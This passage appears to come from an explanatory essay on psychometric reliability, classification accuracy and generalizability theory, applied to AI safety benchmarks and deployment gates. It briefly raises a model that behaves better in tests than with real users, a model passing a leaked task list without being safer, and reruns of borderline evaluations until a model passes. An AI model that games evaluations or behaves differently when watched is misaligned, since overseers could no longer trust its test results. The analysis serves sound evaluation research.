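| 20% | 90% | 93% | 21% |
| 5% | 96% | 97% | 34% |

The overall figures improve because most people are now far from the cut score, where even a poor test classifies them correctly. If the clinic dropped the test and passed everyone, it would still be right about 96% of the time. Fail decisions are right less often because many more people have true scores slightly above the cut than slightly below it, so measurement error moves more people below the cut than above it. Someone who scores exactly at the cut in this clinic has about a 71% chance of having a true score above it.

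As the share of people who fail drops from half to 5%, uncorrected consistency rises from 86% to 96%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, falls from .71 to .62. Reporting kappa therefore helps somewhat, but it is better to report false passes as a share of the people who should have failed, and false failures as a share of those who should have passed. For a deployment gate that rarely blocks anything, an overall accuracy of 97% would be little guide to how many unsafe models get through.

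Decision accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, so failing someone whose true score is one point above the cut counts the same as failing someone 20 points above it. Lee and Harris mention a separate family of indices that weights mistakes by their distance from the cut.

### One case near the cut

Consistency and accuracy, like reliability, depend on the group tested. A test's decisions will be more accurate at a clinic where nearly all patients are healthy than at one where most are borderline, even if its measurement error is the same at both. How safe the decision about one person is depends on how many SEMs their score is from the cut.

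If errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that someone fails despite a true score above the cut depends only on that distance:

| True score above the cut | Chance of failing | Chance of the same result twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 SEM | 31% | 57% |
| 1 SEM | 16% | 73% |
| 2 SEMs | 2% | 96% |

The last column is calculated from p, the chance of failing, using the probability that two independent tests agree, p² + (1 − p)². The university's test has an SEM of 6 points. With a pass mark of 100, an applicant with a true score of 103 would fail 31% of the time and one with a true score of 112 only 2% of the time, a difference that no coefficient for the whole group shows.

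### The error at the cut score

The SEM of 6 points is an average over all applicants. The conditional SEM is the SEM at one score level, such as the cut score, and it can be well above or below that average.

The simplest version treats a test of n right-or-wrong questions as a random draw from a large pool. Answering them is then like tossing a biased coin n times, and the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution. For someone with x right answers,

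conditional SEM = √[x(n − x)/(n − 1)]

On a 40-question test, this gives 3.2 points for someone with 20 right answers, 1.9 for someone with 36, and 0 for someone with all 40.

The formula wrongly gives a perfect score an error of zero because it uses the observed score in place of the true one. Someone whose true success rate is 98% would get 40 out of 40 about 45% of the time. So an evaluator who sees a model refuse 40 out of 40 harmful requests shouldn't conclude that the score has no error.

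Lee and Harris also report the criticism that the binomial formula ignores differences in difficulty between questions. Under classical theory, where every form of the test is equally hard, the formula therefore overestimates the error. But if each test taker could have faced a different random set of questions, some sets would be harder than others, and the formula correctly includes that difference as error.

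Item response theory does take each question's difficulty into account. It models the chance of a right answer as a function of the test taker's ability and the properties of the question. From this one can calculate how much information the question gives at each level of ability. Adding up the information from all the questions gives

conditional SEM = 1/√(information)

A question gives the most information about people who have an even chance of answering it correctly. In the simplest model, where nobody gets a question right by guessing, a question's information is a²P(1 − P). Here P is the chance of a right answer, and a is the discrimination, which is how sharply that chance rises with ability.

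A longer test can be less precise at the cut score, where the pass or fail decision is in doubt. If ability has a standard deviation of 1 and every question has a discrimination of 1.5, ten questions whose difficulty matches the cut score give a conditional SEM of 0.42 at that score. Forty questions whose difficulty is two standard deviations above the cut score give 0.50.

The scale of the cut score also matters. Lee, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Investigation of Various Reliability Statistics*, calculated conditional SEMs for a real 40-question test. The error was largest for middling scores and smallest at the ends when measured in right answers, but the pattern was reversed on the ability scale. Lee and Harris explain that neither pattern is more correct, because converting scores stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. An evaluator should therefore calculate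 the error in the same units as the cut score.

The error near the pass mark matters more than the average error because decisions there can easily go wrong. Suppose two tests each have an average SEM of 6 points, but near the pass mark the first has an SEM of 3 and the second an SEM of 9. An applicant whose true score is 6 points above the mark would fail the first test 2% of the time and the second 25% of the time. The first test's larger errors elsewhere do little harm unless they are big enough to carry distant scores across the mark.

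In *Standard Error of Ability Estimates and the Classification Accuracy and Consistency*, Cheng, Liu and Behrens (2014) prove that, for a given population and cut score, a test with a smaller standard error at every level of ability has higher overall classification accuracy and consistency. Their result doesn't show which of two tests is better when each is more precise in a different range of ability. In that case, the answer depends on where the cut score is.

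### Estimating the indices from one test

The obvious way to measure the consistency of pass or fail decisions is to test everyone twice and count how many decisions change. Testing programmes seldom have the time or a second version of the test, so psychometricians use a model to predict how many decisions would change.

Livingston and Lewis published one of the most widely used methods in 1995. It works for almost any kind of score, including essays and weighted totals, and as Lee and Harris describe it, it has four steps:

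1. Work out the effective test length, which is the number of equally difficult right-or-wrong questions that would have the same reliability as the real test.
2. Estimate how true scores are spread in the group, usually by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for proportions between 0 and 1.
3. For each true score, use the binomial distribution to find the chance p of passing a test of that effective length.
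4. Calculate the chance of getting the same result twice, p² + (1 − p)², and the chance of getting the right result, which is p above the cut and 1 − p below it. Then average both over all the true scores.

If M is the average score, SD the standard deviation, r the reliability, and min and max the lowest and highest possible scores, the formula for the first step is

effective length = [(M − min)(max − M) − r × SD²] / [SD² × (1 − r)]

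An exam might have six essays, each marked out of 10, with an average total of 36, a standard deviation of 8 and a reliability of .85. The effective length is (36 × 24 − .85 × 64)/(64 × .15), or about 84, so the method treats the six essays as if they were 84 short questions.

There is no theoretical reason why errors in essay marks should behave like that, and Lee and Harris call the extension "somewhat ad hoc". They also report that comparison studies found its results close to those of other methods. The greater danger is probably that the reliability coefficient used in the formula leaves out a source of error, such as differences between markers, which would make the estimated consistency too high.

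Rudner's *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees* (2001) uses item response theory instead. For each level of ability, he draws a normal curve around the true value, with the standard error of measurement at that level as its standard deviation, and calculates how much of the area under the curve falls on the wrong side of the cut score. He then averages the results, weighting each level by the share of people at it. The method assumes that the item-response model fits, that errors are normally distributed, and that the distribution of ability is known or well estimated.

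His example is a simulated 50-question test with the cut near the 40th percentile:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| True score above the cut | 53.9% | 5.0% |
| True score below the cut | 6.5% | 34.6% |

The decisions are right 88.5% of the time, but the test fails 8.5% of the people who should pass and passes 15.8% of the people who should fail. Rudner gives the test's reliability as .92. That doesn't fit his average standard error of 0.393, which implies a reliability of about .87 when true ability has a standard deviation of 1. The geometric formula gives an accuracy of 88% for .87 and 91% for .92, so the lower reliability also agrees better with his table.

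Rudner then uses the method to compare possible changes. Adding ten highly discriminating questions aimed at the cut score reduces mistaken failures from 5.0% to 3.6% of all test takers, and mistaken passes from 6.5% to 4.8%. Lowering the cut by 0.15 standard deviations instead reduces the chance that someone who should pass fails from 8.5% to 4.6%, but raises the chance that someone who should fail passes from 15.8% to 23.8%. Rudner calls it misguided to lower the cut as an allowance for measurement error, since error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. This argument holds only if the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad. If one is worse, it may make sense to move the required score, and a guard band makes it stricter.

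Rudner's treatment of retests is less convincing. He cubes the average failure rate of 8.5% and concludes that someone who should pass has only a 0.06% chance of failing three times in a row. But people who fail once despite deserving to pass are mostly close to the cut, so they are likely to fail again. Someone half an SEM above it has about a 3% chance of failing all three attempts, roughly 50 times Rudner's figure. He also puts the chance that someone who should fail passes within three attempts at 43%, although his own assumptions give 40%. Either figure is a strong reason not to let a developer rerun a borderline evaluation until the model passes.

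Lee and colleagues checked several of these methods against real results. They split an 80-question test taken by 3,000 people into two matched halves and set a passing score that about 30% would reach. On the two halves, 87% of people got the same result, and the estimates from a single half ranged from 84% to 87%. On a shorter test covering three subjects, with a reliability of about .73, 77% got the same result and the estimates ranged from 74% to 77%. The geometric formula gives 76% for that reliability.

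The agreement is encouraging, but everybody took both halves in one session. Tiredness, motivation and luck on the day affected both scores alike, so the check covers only errors from the choice of questions. Results from two sittings a month apart would probably agree less often.

### How long a test has to be

Clinicians often prefer short tests because ill or confused patients can't manage long ones. *On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales* (Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer, 2007) examines whether tests of up to 15 questions are reliable enough to decide who gets treatment. Its calculations use imaginary patients whose true scores are known, so there is no doubt about who needs treatment.

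Emons and colleagues used a stricter measure than ordinary decision accuracy. They chose a certainty level, usually 90%, and worked out what share of the patients who needed treatment would get the correct decision at least that often if the test were repeated endlessly. At the 90% level, a patient one SEM above the cut doesn't count toward this share, because the test would classify them correctly only 84% of the time. Emons and colleagues call the share "classification consistency", which is confusing because most psychometricians use that term for agreement between two tests.

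They varied the number of questions (6, 8, 10, 12, 20 or 40), the share of patients needing treatment (50%, 25%, 10% or 5%), the number of possible answers to each question (two or five), and the questions' discrimination, which they set to give a six-question test a coefficient alpha of roughly .60 or .80. In the main calculations, every question's difficulty was exactly at the cut score, which is the best case for the test. The table shows results for questions with two possible answers, with the lower discrimination first.

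| Questions | Half need treatment | One in ten needs treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46% to 66% | 21% to 42% |
| 12 | 61% to 76% | 37% to 56% |
| 20 | 70% to 82% | 47% to 65% |
| 40 | 79% to 87% | 60% to 74% |

They didn't calculate results for exactly 15 questions, but these should fall between the rows for 12 and 20. When only one in ten patients needs treatment, more than a quarter of those who need it are classified with less than 90% certainty, even with 40 good questions. Offering five answers instead of two helps only a little. When half the patients need treatment, a 12-question test with the lower discrimination improves from 61% to 65%.

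According to the paper's summary, short tests classify at most 50% of cases consistently. But several of the short tests in its results do better, and a test of 12 questions with five answer options each reaches 77% under the best conditions.

Emons and colleagues also worked out which true scores are too close to the cut for a pass or fail decision to be 90% certain. With 12 two-answer questions and a cut of 6, this zone runs from 3.8 to 8.2, over a third of the scale. With 40 questions and a cut of 20, it runs from 16 to 24. The binomial SEM gives the same result. It is 3.2 points on the 40-question test, and 10% of a normal curve lies more than 1.28 SEMs above its centre, so the zone extends about 4 points (1.28 × 3.2) on each side of the cut.

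The same arithmetic applies to an AI benchmark of 40 pass-or-fail tasks if the tasks are a random draw from a large pool. If a model must succeed on 50% of the tasks to pass, the decision has less than a 90% chance of being right for any model whose true success rate is between 40% and 60%. Narrowing that range to 45–55% takes about 160 tasks, and narrowing it to 49–51% takes about 4,100.

Emons and colleagues recommend using at least 20 and preferably 40 questions for important decisions, or combining a short test with other information. Otherwise, they would use short tests only for people outside the uncertain zone. This advice is hard to follow exactly, because the zone is defined by true scores and the clinician sees only observed scores. A patient who scores 9 out of 12 appears to be outside the zone but may well have a true score of 8.

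### Whether to pull a score toward the group average

So far the calculations have started from a true score and asked what the test would show. A decision-maker has to reason in the other direction, from one observed score to a true score nobody has seen. Kelley, who published the early minimums for reliability, also gave his name to the usual formula for this:

estimated true score = r × observed score + (1 − r) × group average

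This formula gives the estimate of 60 for the trainee pilot who scored 70. On the university's test, which has an average of 100 and a reliability of .84, it gives an estimate of 108.4 for an applicant who scores 110.

Kelley's estimate is more accurate on average because more applicants have a true score of 106 than of 114. An observed 110 therefore comes more often from an applicant at 106 who was lucky than from one at 114 who was unlucky. Across all applicants, the typical error is 6 points for the observed score and 5.5 for Kelley's estimate. The gain is much larger for an unreliable test. At the pilot's reliability of .5, the typical error drops from 14 points to 10.

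Kelley's estimate lowers the average error across the group but raises the typical error for some applicants. If someone with a true score of 130 took the test many times, their observed scores would average 130, but their Kelley estimates would average only 125. On the university's test, Kelley's estimate has a smaller typical error than the observed score for applicants whose true scores are within about 20 points of the average, who make up about 86% of the group. It has a larger one for the other 14%, including the most gifted.

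Choosing the group is a harder problem. Suppose two applicants both score 110, but the average is 100 at the first applicant's school and 120 at the second's. If the reliability is .84 within each school, their estimates are 108.4 and 111.6. With a pass mark of 110, the first applicant fails and the second passes, even though they had the same test score.

One defence of using the school averages is that they are real information and lead to fewer wrong decisions overall. The objection is that the first applicant fails because of how other pupils did. Each applicant also belongs to many groups, such as a school, an age group and a country, and each group gives a different estimate. Once someone has picked a group, the statistics show which estimate has the smaller average error, but they can't show that it is fair to hold the group's results against one person.

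Fairness to the test taker matters less when the case is an AI model, but the choice of comparison group can still change the decision. The safety benchmark has an SEM of 3 points and a release limit of 80, and a new model scores 84. If the comparison group is the five leading models, with an average of 78 and a standard deviation of 4, the reliability is .44 and Kelley's estimate of the new model's true score is 80.6. Assuming normal scores, there is about a 38% chance that the true score is below the limit. If the group is instead the 20 varied models, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, the estimate is 83.5 and the chance falls to about 12%.

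The leading models are arguably the better comparison, since the new model probably resembles them more than it resembles outdated ones. But a developer evaluates a new model partly because it may differ from its predecessors, and pulling its score toward theirs assumes that it doesn't differ much. With more testing, the estimate depends less on this assumption. If the developer cut the SEM from 3 points to 1 and the model still scored 84, the two estimates would be about 83.3 and 83.9. Both are more than three SEMs above the limit, so the choice of group would hardly affect the decision.

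## Which sources of variation count as error

The safety benchmark in the earlier examples has an SEM of 3 points, but any SEM depends on what varies between repetitions. If an evaluator runs the same tasks again, a model's score might typically move by 1 point. If the evaluator also draws new tasks and connects the model to different tools, the score might move by 6. A score of 84 is therefore four SEMs above a limit of 80 when the tasks and tools stay the same, but less than one SEM above it when they change.

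The equation X = T + E puts every source of random variation into the single term E, so it gives no basis for choosing which definition to use. Generalizability theory splits E up. Lee and Harris describe it as an extension of classical theory and credit its first full treatment to a 1972 book by the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues.

### Objects, facets and variance components

The object of measurement is what the score is about. This is usually a pupil in a school, while in AI it may be a language model, or a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. A facet is a condition of testing that could have been different. In Lee and Harris's example of a writing exam, the facets are the essay prompts and the raters who mark the essays.

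The evaluator first decides which other prompts and raters would have been acceptable substitutes. A pupil's true score is their average score over all of them. The evaluator then collects data, ideally with every pupil answering every prompt and every rater marking every essay, and estimates seven variance components. Pupils, prompts and raters have one each, and so does each pair of these. The pupil-by-rater component, for example, is large if raters disagree about which pupils write well. The seventh component, the residual, contains the three-way interaction and everything left over.

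The evaluator can use these components in a planning study, which psychometricians call a decision study, to project the precision of future exams. Averaging over several conditions divides the matching component by the number of conditions. For an exam with four prompts and two raters, the evaluator divides the prompt component by 4, the pupil-by-rater component by 2, and the residual by 8 (4 × 2).

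If each rater marks different prompts, a harsh rater looks the same in the data as a hard prompt. So Lee and Harris generally prefer that every rater mark every prompt in the first study, even if the final exam will not work that way.

### Why a hard task matters for a limit but not for a ranking

Suppose two models score 84 and 82 on the safety benchmark, and the limit is 80. The evaluator then replaces the tasks with a new set from the same source that happens to be harder for every model, and the scores drop to 78 and 76. Someone choosing the safer model would still choose the first, but someone applying the limit would now block both.

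Generalizability theory therefore distinguishes two kinds of error. Relative error is the part that can change a model's standing compared with other models. Absolute error is the whole distance between the observed score and the true score. Each has its own coefficient:

generalizability coefficient = object variance / (object variance + relative error variance)

dependability coefficient = object variance / (object variance + absolute error variance)

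Absolute error includes shifts that affect every model equally, which relative error leaves out. The dependability coefficient uses absolute error, so for the same design it is never higher than the generalizability coefficient, which uses relative error. A deployment gate compares a score with a fixed limit, so the dependability coefficient is the appropriate one to use.

The shared shifts cancel out of a ranking only if all the models were tested on the same tasks with the same scaffolds. If developers obtained the scores with different scaffolds, those shifts can change the order too.

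### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. They describe single attempts at single tasks, on a scale where the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| Source of variation | Variance | Divide by number of | Can change a ranking | Can change a score's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.0 | (signal) | | |
| Scaffolds | 0.3 | scaffolds | no | yes |
| Tasks | 2.0 | tasks | no | yes |
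| Model by scaffold | 0.4 | scaffolds | yes | yes |
| Model by task | 0.5 | tasks | yes | yes |
| Scaffold by task | 0.2 | tasks × scaffolds | no | yes |
| Residual | 3.3 | tasks × scaffolds | yes | yes |

With 100 tasks and one scaffold,

relative error variance = 0.4/1 + 0.5/100 + 3.3/100 = 0.438

absolute error variance = 0.438 + 0.3/1 + 2.0/100 + 0.2/100 = 0.76

The generalizability coefficient is 1/1.438, or about .70, and the dependability coefficient is 1/1.76, or about .57. The same formulas give the results for other designs:

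| Tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | .70 | .57 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | .71 | .59 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | .87 | .76 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | .90 | .83 |

Using ten times as many tasks raises the generalizability coefficient almost not at all. The Spearman-Brown formula would predict a rise from .70 to about .96, because it assumes all the error shrinks as a test gets longer. Here most of the error comes from using only one scaffold, and extra tasks don't reduce that. Even with infinitely many tasks, the coefficient could not exceed 1/1.4, or .71. Spreading the original 100 attempts over four scaffolds raises it far more than adding 900 attempts in one.

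The same algebra applies to any facet with a single condition. Anand (2026) derives such a ceiling for single-judge benchmarks in *Ask Which, Not How Good*.

### Dependability at the cut score

The dependability coefficient takes no account of where the limit is. Psychometricians have an index that does, written Φ(λ), where Φ is the usual symbol for dependability and λ stands for the cut score. If μ is the average true score in the group, then

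Φ(λ) = [object variance + (μ − λ)²] / [object variance + (μ − λ)² + absolute error variance]

Φ(λ) is the average squared distance of the true scores from the cut, divided by the average squared distance of the observed scores from the cut. It is lowest when the cut is at the group's average, where it equals the ordinary dependability coefficient.

Φ(λ) differs from the probability that a decision is right, though the two are easily confused. In the invented example with 100 tasks and one scaffold, a cut at the average gives a Φ(λ) of .57, but about 77% of the decisions would be right if scores are normally distributed. Moving the cut two units below the average raises Φ(λ) to 5/5.76, or .87, and the share of right decisions to about 94%. The scores are no more precise, though, and about 35% of the models that should fail would still pass.

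All three coefficients still depend on which models are in the group, so a decision about one model near the limit needs the SEM. The absolute SEM here is √0.76, or 0.87 units. An evaluator who calculated the SEM from the generalizability coefficient would get √0.438, or 0.66 units, making the margin about a quarter too narrow.

### What current agent benchmarks can rank

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), Hardy, Azam and colleagues applied this theory to 22 benchmarks of AI agents. Their main results come from the nine on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison run by researchers at Princeton. The data contain 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks, by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. The same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models.

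Each attempt ends in success or failure, so they modelled the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For each benchmark, they wrote it as a sum:

log-odds = average + task + model + scaffold + task-by-model + task-by-scaffold + model-by-scaffold

Each term after the average has its own variance. The residual variance on this scale is always π²/3, or about 3.3. They then calculated the generalizability coefficient twice, once with the model as the object and once with the combination of model and scaffold, which they call a system. Four of the nine benchmarks show the pattern:

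| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking of systems | Ranking of models | Ranking of models, endless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | .972 | .841 | .892 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | .944 | .572 | .669 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | .990 | .318 | .325 |
| Online-Mind2Web (tasks on live websites) | 300 | .974 | .148 | .153 |

Across all nine, the coefficient for systems runs from .935 to .994 and the one for models from .148 to .841. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most .097, on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web has the most tasks of the four benchmarks in the table, but its coefficient for models is the lowest because models that do well in one scaffold often don't do well in another.

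The exact coefficients for models are very uncertain. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, typically a general one and one or two built for that benchmark, and treating these as a random sample of scaffolds is questionable. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the rankings from two scaffolds would agree. For Online-Mind2Web, their estimate is .151, with a 95% interval from .004 to .577.

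Using several benchmarks helps more than adding tasks. With the same total number of tasks, spreading them over all nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected coefficient for ranking models from about .44 to .75. Most of this gain comes from reducing the error that arises when models, or models in particular scaffolds, happen to suit a benchmark. The estimated variance from this source falls from about 0.57 with one benchmark to about 0.06 with nine, while the variance between models is about 0.61. Another 0.13 of error comes from models that suit the scaffold on every benchmark, and adding benchmarks does not reduce it.

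Hardy and colleagues used a planning study to estimate how much running fewer tasks could save. The full set of evaluations costs more than $47,000. Running 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability coefficient of about .71.

A deployment gate can't always benefit from pooling benchmarks. A developer deciding whether a model is too helpful to someone building a biological weapon learns little from its customer service scores, and would need several benchmarks of that danger. Pooling also improves the reliability of a score's level less than that of a ranking. If both benchmarks and scaffolds count as samples, the same estimates imply a dependability coefficient of only about .28 for nine benchmarks and one scaffold, because average scores vary so much between benchmarks and between scaffolds.

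### How much lower dependability is

In an appendix, Hardy and colleagues note that a different scaffold or set of tasks can shift every model's score equally and so reverse a decision based on a deployment threshold. They calculated dependability on the ordinary scale of success rates and found it lower than the ranking coefficient on all nine benchmarks. On several, dependability stayed near zero even as extra tasks improved the ranking. They conclude that these data are too noisy to support any reliable absolute score.

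Dependability can't exceed generalizability, but there is good reason to doubt that it is near zero. The calculation depends heavily on the variance between scaffolds, which is very hard to estimate from two or three scaffolds. For GAIA, Hardy and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear model by two methods. Scaffolds account for 4% of the variance under the standard method and 47% under the Bayesian one, which Hardy and colleagues used to calculate dependability. With one scaffold, the dependability coefficient would be up to about .39 using the 4% estimate and about .04 using the 47% estimate.

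The appendix uses a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about how large each standard deviation is likely to be. Here, that assumption puts about half its weight on values above 1.9, although success rates only run from 0 to 1. With so few scaffolds, the data can't do much to correct this. So the appendix is better evidence that nobody has measured the dependability of these benchmarks than that their dependability is close to zero.

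In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models from different developers score 1,946 earnings-call transcripts on 13 measures, such as sentiment and uncertainty. The transcripts are the object of measurement, and the scoring model is the facet. On average, 34% of the variance in a single model's scores came from differences between transcripts, 33% from some models scoring higher overall than others, and 32% from models disagreeing about particular transcripts.

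Averaging the seven models' scores removes much of this error, but more for rankings than for score levels. Across the 13 measures, the average had a generalizability coefficient of .84 for rankings and a dependability coefficient of .72 for score levels.

| Measure | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | .97 | .95 |
| Uncertainty | .90 | .65 |
| Integrity | .76 | .51 |
| Share of specific words | .49 | .22 |

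The seven models rank calls in largely the same order by uncertainty but give them different scores. A researcher comparing companies can use the average score with some confidence. A regulator investigating every company above a fixed score would have much less reason to rely on it. Boustanifar and Mansouri say that dependability is the relevant coefficient for fixed thresholds.

The models agreed least on the measure in the last row of the table, even though they had explicit instructions to count names, dates, amounts and other specific words and divide by the length of the text. A precise scoring rule therefore does not guarantee that scorers will apply it the same way.

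### Three claims from one set of results

In generalizability theory, the investigator chooses which facets count as error. Lee and Harris show that treating a facet as fixed moves its interaction with the object of measurement from error into the true score. This raises the coefficient but narrows the claim that the score supports.

In the invented example, the same 100 attempts in one scaffold could support any of these claims:

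| What the gate makes a claim about | Absolute error variance | SEM |
|---|---|---|
| The model, in scaffolds and on tasks like these | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| The model in this scaffold, on tasks like these | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| The model in this scaffold, on exactly these tasks | 0.033 at most | 0.18 at most |

A developer could reduce the SEM from 0.87 to 0.24 by narrowing what it claims the score measures, without running any new tests. This can be legitimate, but the approval then has to be limited to that narrower claim.

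### If the product ships with one scaffold

If users can reach the model only through one scaffold, the scaffold is part of the object of measurement, and its effect on the score isn't error. Testing the model in other scaffolds would only measure products that don't exist. The approval covers only the model in that one scaffold, so the developer needs new evidence before it changes the scaffold or offers the model in another.

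Many models don't ship this way. A developer that lets customers connect the model to their own software, or publishes its weights, can't know which scaffolds people will use, so score differences between scaffolds count as error again.

For a dangerous capability, even an average over scaffolds may be the wrong quantity to estimate, because someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the scaffold that works best. In the invented example, scaffolds shift one model's score with a variance of 0.3 + 0.4, or a standard deviation of 0.84. If these shifts follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 scaffolds would score about 1.6 units above the average. Testing more scaffolds would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not close that gap. The developer would have to set its limit for the score with the best scaffold it can find.

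### If the limit refers to a fixed list of tasks

A rule might require a model to refuse at least 95 of 100 listed requests. The difficulty of those requests is then part of the rule, so the only error is variation between runs and any variation in the scoring.

Treating the tasks as fixed is reasonable if the list covers everything the rule is about, such as a set of outputs that a law prohibits by name. Usually, though, the tasks were chosen as examples of a wider danger. A developer that treats them as fixed may claim only that the model passed these tasks, but people normally want to know whether it would pass others like them. If the list leaks into the training data, a model can pass every task on it without being any safer elsewhere.

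Instead of using a fixed limit, a gate can require the new model to do no worse than a released one on the same tasks and in the same scaffold. Shifts that affect both models equally then cancel, leaving only relative error, which counts twice because both models' scores contain it. In the invented example, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.438), or 0.94, slightly larger than the 0.87 for a fixed limit.

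The comparison works better when the shared shifts are larger. Hardy and colleagues' pooled estimates, applied to one benchmark with 50 tasks and one scaffold, give about 1.0 for the comparison and 1.3 for the fixed limit. With the comparison, however, a series of models could pass one after another, each worse than the last by an amount too small to detect.

### Reruns and prompt wording

A language model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. This variation is part of the model's behavior, and a failure rate of 1% may be exactly what a gate should catch. The error comes from seeing only a sample of runs, so the claim should be about the failure rate, with a margin for sampling error.

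Evaluators can measure run-to-run variation only by repeating runs, and Hardy and colleagues' data rarely contain a second attempt by the same model at the same task in the same scaffold. The residual therefore combines run-to-run variation with the tendency of particular models to do well on particular tasks in particular scaffolds, which is why the table of three claims uses "at most". The distinction matters for planning because reruns reduce only the run-to-run part, while new tasks reduce both parts if the tasks are a sample.

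Repeated runs can also be copies of the first run. When Anand had judges score the same answers three times, 99.8% of the repeats were at first byte-for-byte identical, because the service relaying the requests had stored the first response and was returning it again. If he had not checked the response identifiers, he would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

Variation from prompt wording can be either signal or error. Anand tested 14 models with three prompt configurations each and treated the 42 combinations as separate systems, so the differences between configurations were part of what he measured. This suits a developer that will deploy the model with its own fixed instructions. But the developer doesn't control how users phrase their questions, and an evaluation with one phrasing per request supports a claim about that phrasing only. A claim about ordinary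 users needs a sample of phrasings, and a claim about hostile users needs a search for the phrasing that works best, as with scaffolds.

### After a model update

An updated model is a new object of measurement. If a developer treated versions as a facet, the true score would be an average over versions, but nobody uses an average of versions. Strictly, an approval covers only the version the developer tested.

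Developers who frequently update a model may find it impractical to repeat the full evaluation each time. They could instead measure how much past updates changed the score and count that variation as error. Suppose the product in the invented example has one scaffold, and past updates typically moved its score by 0.5 units in either direction. If an approval also covers the next update, the error variance is 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.31, and the SEM rises from 0.24 to 0.56.

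This works only if the next update resembles the earlier ones and is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Developers usually update a model to make it more capable, so its score on a dangerous capability is likely to drift upwards. A wider margin for random error doesn't correct for that drift. An update that changes the training method or adds new tools gives even less reason to rely on the old approval.

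## Errors that repeated testing does not reveal

Generalizability theory can measure the effect of a condition only if the evaluator varies that condition. If one lenient judge scores every answer in every repetition, its leniency never shows up as variation. A model that behaves better in tests than with real users causes the same problem, because every repetition is a test. In both cases the scores can agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction.

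Repeating a test does not reveal an error that recurs every time. Psychometricians therefore distinguish reliability, which is how closely repetitions agree, from validity, which is whether the evidence supports the conclusion people draw from a score, such as that a model is safe to release. A recurring error damages validity but leaves reliability high.

### What a constant error does to the numbers

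One can split the true score into the quality Q that the evaluator wants to measure and a systematic error B. The observed score is then

X = Q + B + E

More testing shrinks E but not B, so the typical distance between the score and the quality is

typical error = √(B² + SEM²)

Suppose a model should score 77 on the safety benchmark, where the SEM is 3 points and the release limit is 80, but a lenient judge adds 6 points. The model will average 83 and pass 84% of the time. If the developer makes the benchmark nine times as long, the SEM drops to 1 point and the model passes 99.9% of the time. The extra testing makes a false approval nearly certain, while reducing the typical error only from 6.7 to 6.1 points.

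A systematic error can even raise the reliability coefficient. In the earlier example, the scores of the five leading models had an observed variance of 16 and an error variance of 9, which gave a reliability of .44. If the judge is also more lenient with some of these models than with others for reasons unrelated to safety, and this adds 9 to the observed variance, the reliability rises to 16/25, or .64.

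### A judge whose errors favour passing

To measure a judge's systematic errors, an evaluator needs gold labels, which are correct verdicts established independently of the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, got them by constructing 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question has a checklist of ten facts, and each answer includes a random selection of them. Zhu usually replaced a missing fact with a similar-looking sentence that had different content, and otherwise left a gap. An answer about refrigerators, for example, wrongly claims that evaporation releases heat into the interior.

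The judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, had to decide whether each fact was present in an answer. It gave usable verdicts on 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. It marked 84 absent facts as present (10.4% of the absent facts) and one present fact as absent (0.1% of the present facts). With a pass mark of six facts, 18 of the 180 pass or fail decisions were wrong, and at least 17 of those passed an answer that should have failed.

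The usual reliability coefficient does not reveal this. Coefficient alpha, called KR-20 for yes-or-no verdicts, was .5223 on the judge's verdicts and .5231 on the gold labels. A perfect scorer would therefore have got about the same value, so the judge's errors do not explain why it is low. It is low because Zhu chose the facts in each answer largely at random, so knowing that an answer contains one fact does little to predict whether it contains another. The average correlation between two facts is .098, which gives a coefficient of .52 for ten facts under the Spearman-Brown formula.

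Zhu then simulated other sets of answers, keeping the judge's error rate at 4.72%. KR-20 was .01 when all the answers were built to contain about the same share of the facts, and .68 when the share varied widely. One school test had two different coefficients for the same reason. A judge that was wrong 10% of the time on a moderately varied set had almost the same coefficient (.451) as one wrong 20% of the time on a more varied set (.457).

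The close match between .5223 and .5231 is partly a coincidence. If the judge's errors had been independent of each other, KR-20 would have dropped to about .47. But the errors tended to fall in the same answers, which pushed KR-20 back up because it counts clustered errors as real differences between answers.

Φ(λ) and Livingston-Lewis accuracy look more suitable for a pass or fail decision, because both account for the pass mark. Both can be calculated without gold labels. The table compares them with the share of the judge's decisions that matched the gold labels.

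| Facts needed to pass | Decisions matching gold | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), perfect scorer | Livingston-Lewis, judge | Livingston-Lewis, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | .74 | .68 | 88% | 85% |
| 5 | 93% | .60 | .54 | 81% | 78% |
| 6 | 90% | .52 | .54 | 76% | 75% |
| 7 | 92% | .61 | .67 | 75% | 77% |

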